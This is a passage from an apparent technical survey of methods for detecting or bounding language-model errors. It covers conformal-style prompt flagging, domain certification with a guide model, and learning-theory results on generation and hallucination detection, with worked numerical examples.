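Testing four scores separately raises the chance of a false alarm, so the method sorts the four p-values from lowest to highest and compares each with a different limit. For a false-alarm rate of 10%, the limits are 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%, leaving out a small safety margin. If the p-values are 2%, 2.3%, 30% and 50%, the lowest is above its limit of 1.2%, but the second is below its limit of 2.4%. The method therefore flags the prompt, although neither of the two low p-values would have been enough on its own.

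The scores in the experiments measure how much 20 answers to the same prompt differ, for example in meaning or in wording. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combined method detected 57% to 71% of the bad prompts among questions about short passages and 82% to 91% among trivia questions, depending on which of four models answered. Some single scores did slightly better in some cases but were less reliable. For example, similarity of wording was the best score for one model on the passages, detecting 73%, but it detected only 45% for the same model on trivia. The combined method was never more than about 4.5 percentage points behind the best single score.

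The theory limits only the false alarm rate. It doesn't guarantee that the tests will catch any particular share of bad prompts, because the calibration set contains only good prompts and bad ones might look like them. For example, a model that repeats the same misconception in all 20 answers would have low scores on every test. The experiments used 1,000 good prompts, fewer than the theorem needs for a strong guarantee, so Li, Magesh and Veeravalli adjusted the thresholds by experiment to reach the 10% rate.

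The labels came from ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. An answer counted as good if it scored above 0.3 against the reference answer, and a prompt counted as good if at least 18 of its 20 answers were good. "Obama was inaugurated in 2008" shares four of its five words, in the same order, with "Obama was inaugurated in 2009", so it scores 0.8. If the 2009 sentence were the reference, this procedure would label the false answer as good, and flagging it would count as a false alarm, which the guarantee limits.

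### Limiting what a system can output

A deployer may care more about the worst question than the average one. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit on how likely a model is to produce an unwanted text, whatever the prompt. It defines a target set of texts, such as a health service chatbot's answers to health questions, and a forbidden set, F, of texts outside the target set that would cause trouble, such as tax advice from the same chatbot. Harmless gibberish may belong to neither set.

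Their system uses two models. One is an ordinary language model, which gives a text y the probability p̂(y | x) after the prompt x. The other is a small guide model, G, which has learned only from texts in the target domain. G never sees the prompt, so nothing a user writes can change the probability G(y) that it gives to a particular text. The ordinary model writes a response of N tokens, and the system accepts it if

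log₂ [p̂(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

This is a likelihood ratio like those used to detect unfamiliar images, but it uses a model of the wanted domain instead of a background model. The deployer chooses k. If the system rejects a response, the ordinary model generates another. After T rejections (T no longer means temperature here), the system declines to answer.

The rule leads directly to a bound. A text can get through on a given try only if p̂(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and the chance that the ordinary model writes it on that try is p̂(y | x). With T tries, the chance is at most T times as large. For every prompt x, therefore,

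probability that the system outputs y ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

Let N = 20, T = 1 and k = log₂ 5, so that the ordinary model may give a token up to five times the probability that G does, on average. Since 2^(kN) is then 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, we get:

| Text of 20 tokens | p̂ per token | G per token | Ratio per token | Decision | Limit for any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | Accept | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
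| Tax advice | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | Reject | about 10⁻²⁶ |

The probability of the tax advice is at most 5²⁰ × 0.01²⁰, or 0.05²⁰. A prompt could reach this limit by making the ordinary model give each token a probability of 5%. If the prompt made the text any likelier, the system would reject the text.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science and medical questions. They set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of texts from the target domain. With this setting, 95% of the texts from outside the domain had limits below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three tests. For the medical system, the typical limit was about 24 orders of magnitude lower than the probability the ordinary model gave the same text after a normal prompt.

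Tighter limits make the system reject more correct answers. On a benchmark of medical research questions, the ordinary model scored 73.4%. Emde and colleagues then counted an item as correct only if the system also accepted the correct written answer. When they required a limit of 10⁻⁵ or less for every off-topic text in their test set, the score was 66.7%, and at 10⁻¹⁰ it was 47.7%. G only has to recognise the domain, so it could be a small fraction of the main model's size. Using G alone would also keep the system on topic, but G is far worse at answering questions.

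### One text at a time

Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that handles ten requests a second, or roughly 300 million a year, and is allowed one forbidden response a year. They suggest limiting the probability of a forbidden text to about 10⁻⁹. That would be right if only one text were forbidden, but there are a great many ways to give tax advice. If a billion of them each have a limit of 10⁻⁹, the limits add up to 1, which doesn't restrict how often the service gives tax advice.

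Their paper acknowledges that adding up the limits over the whole forbidden set is intractable, and certifies the worst single text in a finite test set instead. We can see how demanding a bound on the whole set would be. For forbidden texts of the same length N, the sum is

2^(kN) × T × G(F)

where G(F) is the total probability that the guide gives to all of them. In our example, 2^(kN) is about 10¹⁴. To keep the chance of any 20-token forbidden response below 10⁻⁵, G would have to give all such texts together a probability of less than about 10⁻¹⁹. Nobody could confirm that by sampling from G. The certificate is still useful against the repetition of a known text, but it is much weaker as a promise that the system will stay on topic.

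It also doesn't measure truth. The false claim "People use only ten per cent of their brains" would fit a health chatbot's domain, and G might give it a higher probability than an accurate but technical sentence about the brain. Emde and colleagues expect that a small guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. G also ignores the prompt, so it can't check whether an answer fits the question. In their example, a tax chatbot may correctly answer "once a year" when asked how often a report is due, and the system might accept the same answer when somebody asks how often to shower.

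### Learning the boundary from valid examples

The methods so far require someone to label answers, choose a domain or decide how serious an error is. A language model learns mainly from text that people wrote, which doesn't come with a list of invalid strings. Could a learner work out the boundary of the valid strings from valid examples alone?

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study an abstract version of this problem. An opponent picks a set of valid strings from a known, possibly infinite list of candidate sets and reveals its members one by one. The learner succeeds at generation if, after some point, everything it outputs is valid and new.

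Integers can stand in for strings. Let the candidate sets be the integers from 0 upwards, those from −1 upwards, those from −2 upwards and so on, together with the set of all integers. Suppose the lowest number a learner has seen is −7. If it guesses that the set starts at −7 but the true set is all integers, a lower number will always turn up later and the learner will keep changing its guess. If it guesses all integers but the set starts at −7, no valid example will ever show that the guess is wrong. No strategy settles on the right set in every case. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) credits the general result to E. Mark Gold, who proved in 1967 that identifying a language from valid examples alone is impossible even for some simple families of languages.

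Generating valid numbers is easy by comparison. The learner can output any positive number that hasn't appeared yet, which is valid whichever set the opponent chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a strategy for generating valid outputs exists for every list of candidates that can be numbered first, second, third and so on. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines their method. The learner keeps a chain of candidates that contain all the examples so far, each inside the one before, and outputs a new string from a set far down the chain. Eventually the true set is in the chain and the learner draws from it or from a set inside it, so its outputs are valid even though it may never identify the true set.

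The theorem guarantees success after a finite number of examples but generally doesn't specify that number. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes a stronger result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan for a finite list of candidates, in which the number of different examples needed depends only on the list.

The learner in our example is always right, but it never outputs a negative number that it hasn't seen. To cover the negative numbers, it would have to know how far down they go. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies this conflict between validity and breadth, and connects a lack of breadth to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow part of what it should. As Kalai and colleagues summarise the finding, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail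 to produce the full range of valid ones. Allowing some errors doesn't remove the difficulty. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for every rate of hallucination, there is a collection of languages that a learner can generate at that rate but not at a lower one. It is still an open question when a higher error rate can allow more breadth.

Detecting errors is harder than avoiding them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a detector that is given valid examples and must decide whether a model ever produces anything outside the valid set. It proves that this task is as hard as identifying the set. Suppose the model in our example outputs all whole numbers. If the lowest valid example so far is −7, the detector can't determine whether −8 is an error or a valid number that hasn't come up yet.

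If somebody marks −8 as invalid, that single label is enough to show that the model makes errors. The same paper proves that detection is always possible in the limit when the detector also receives labelled invalid examples. But in that theorem the detector eventually receives a correct label for every possible string. Developers have only a finite number of labels, and somebody has to compare an output with a reference to produce each one.
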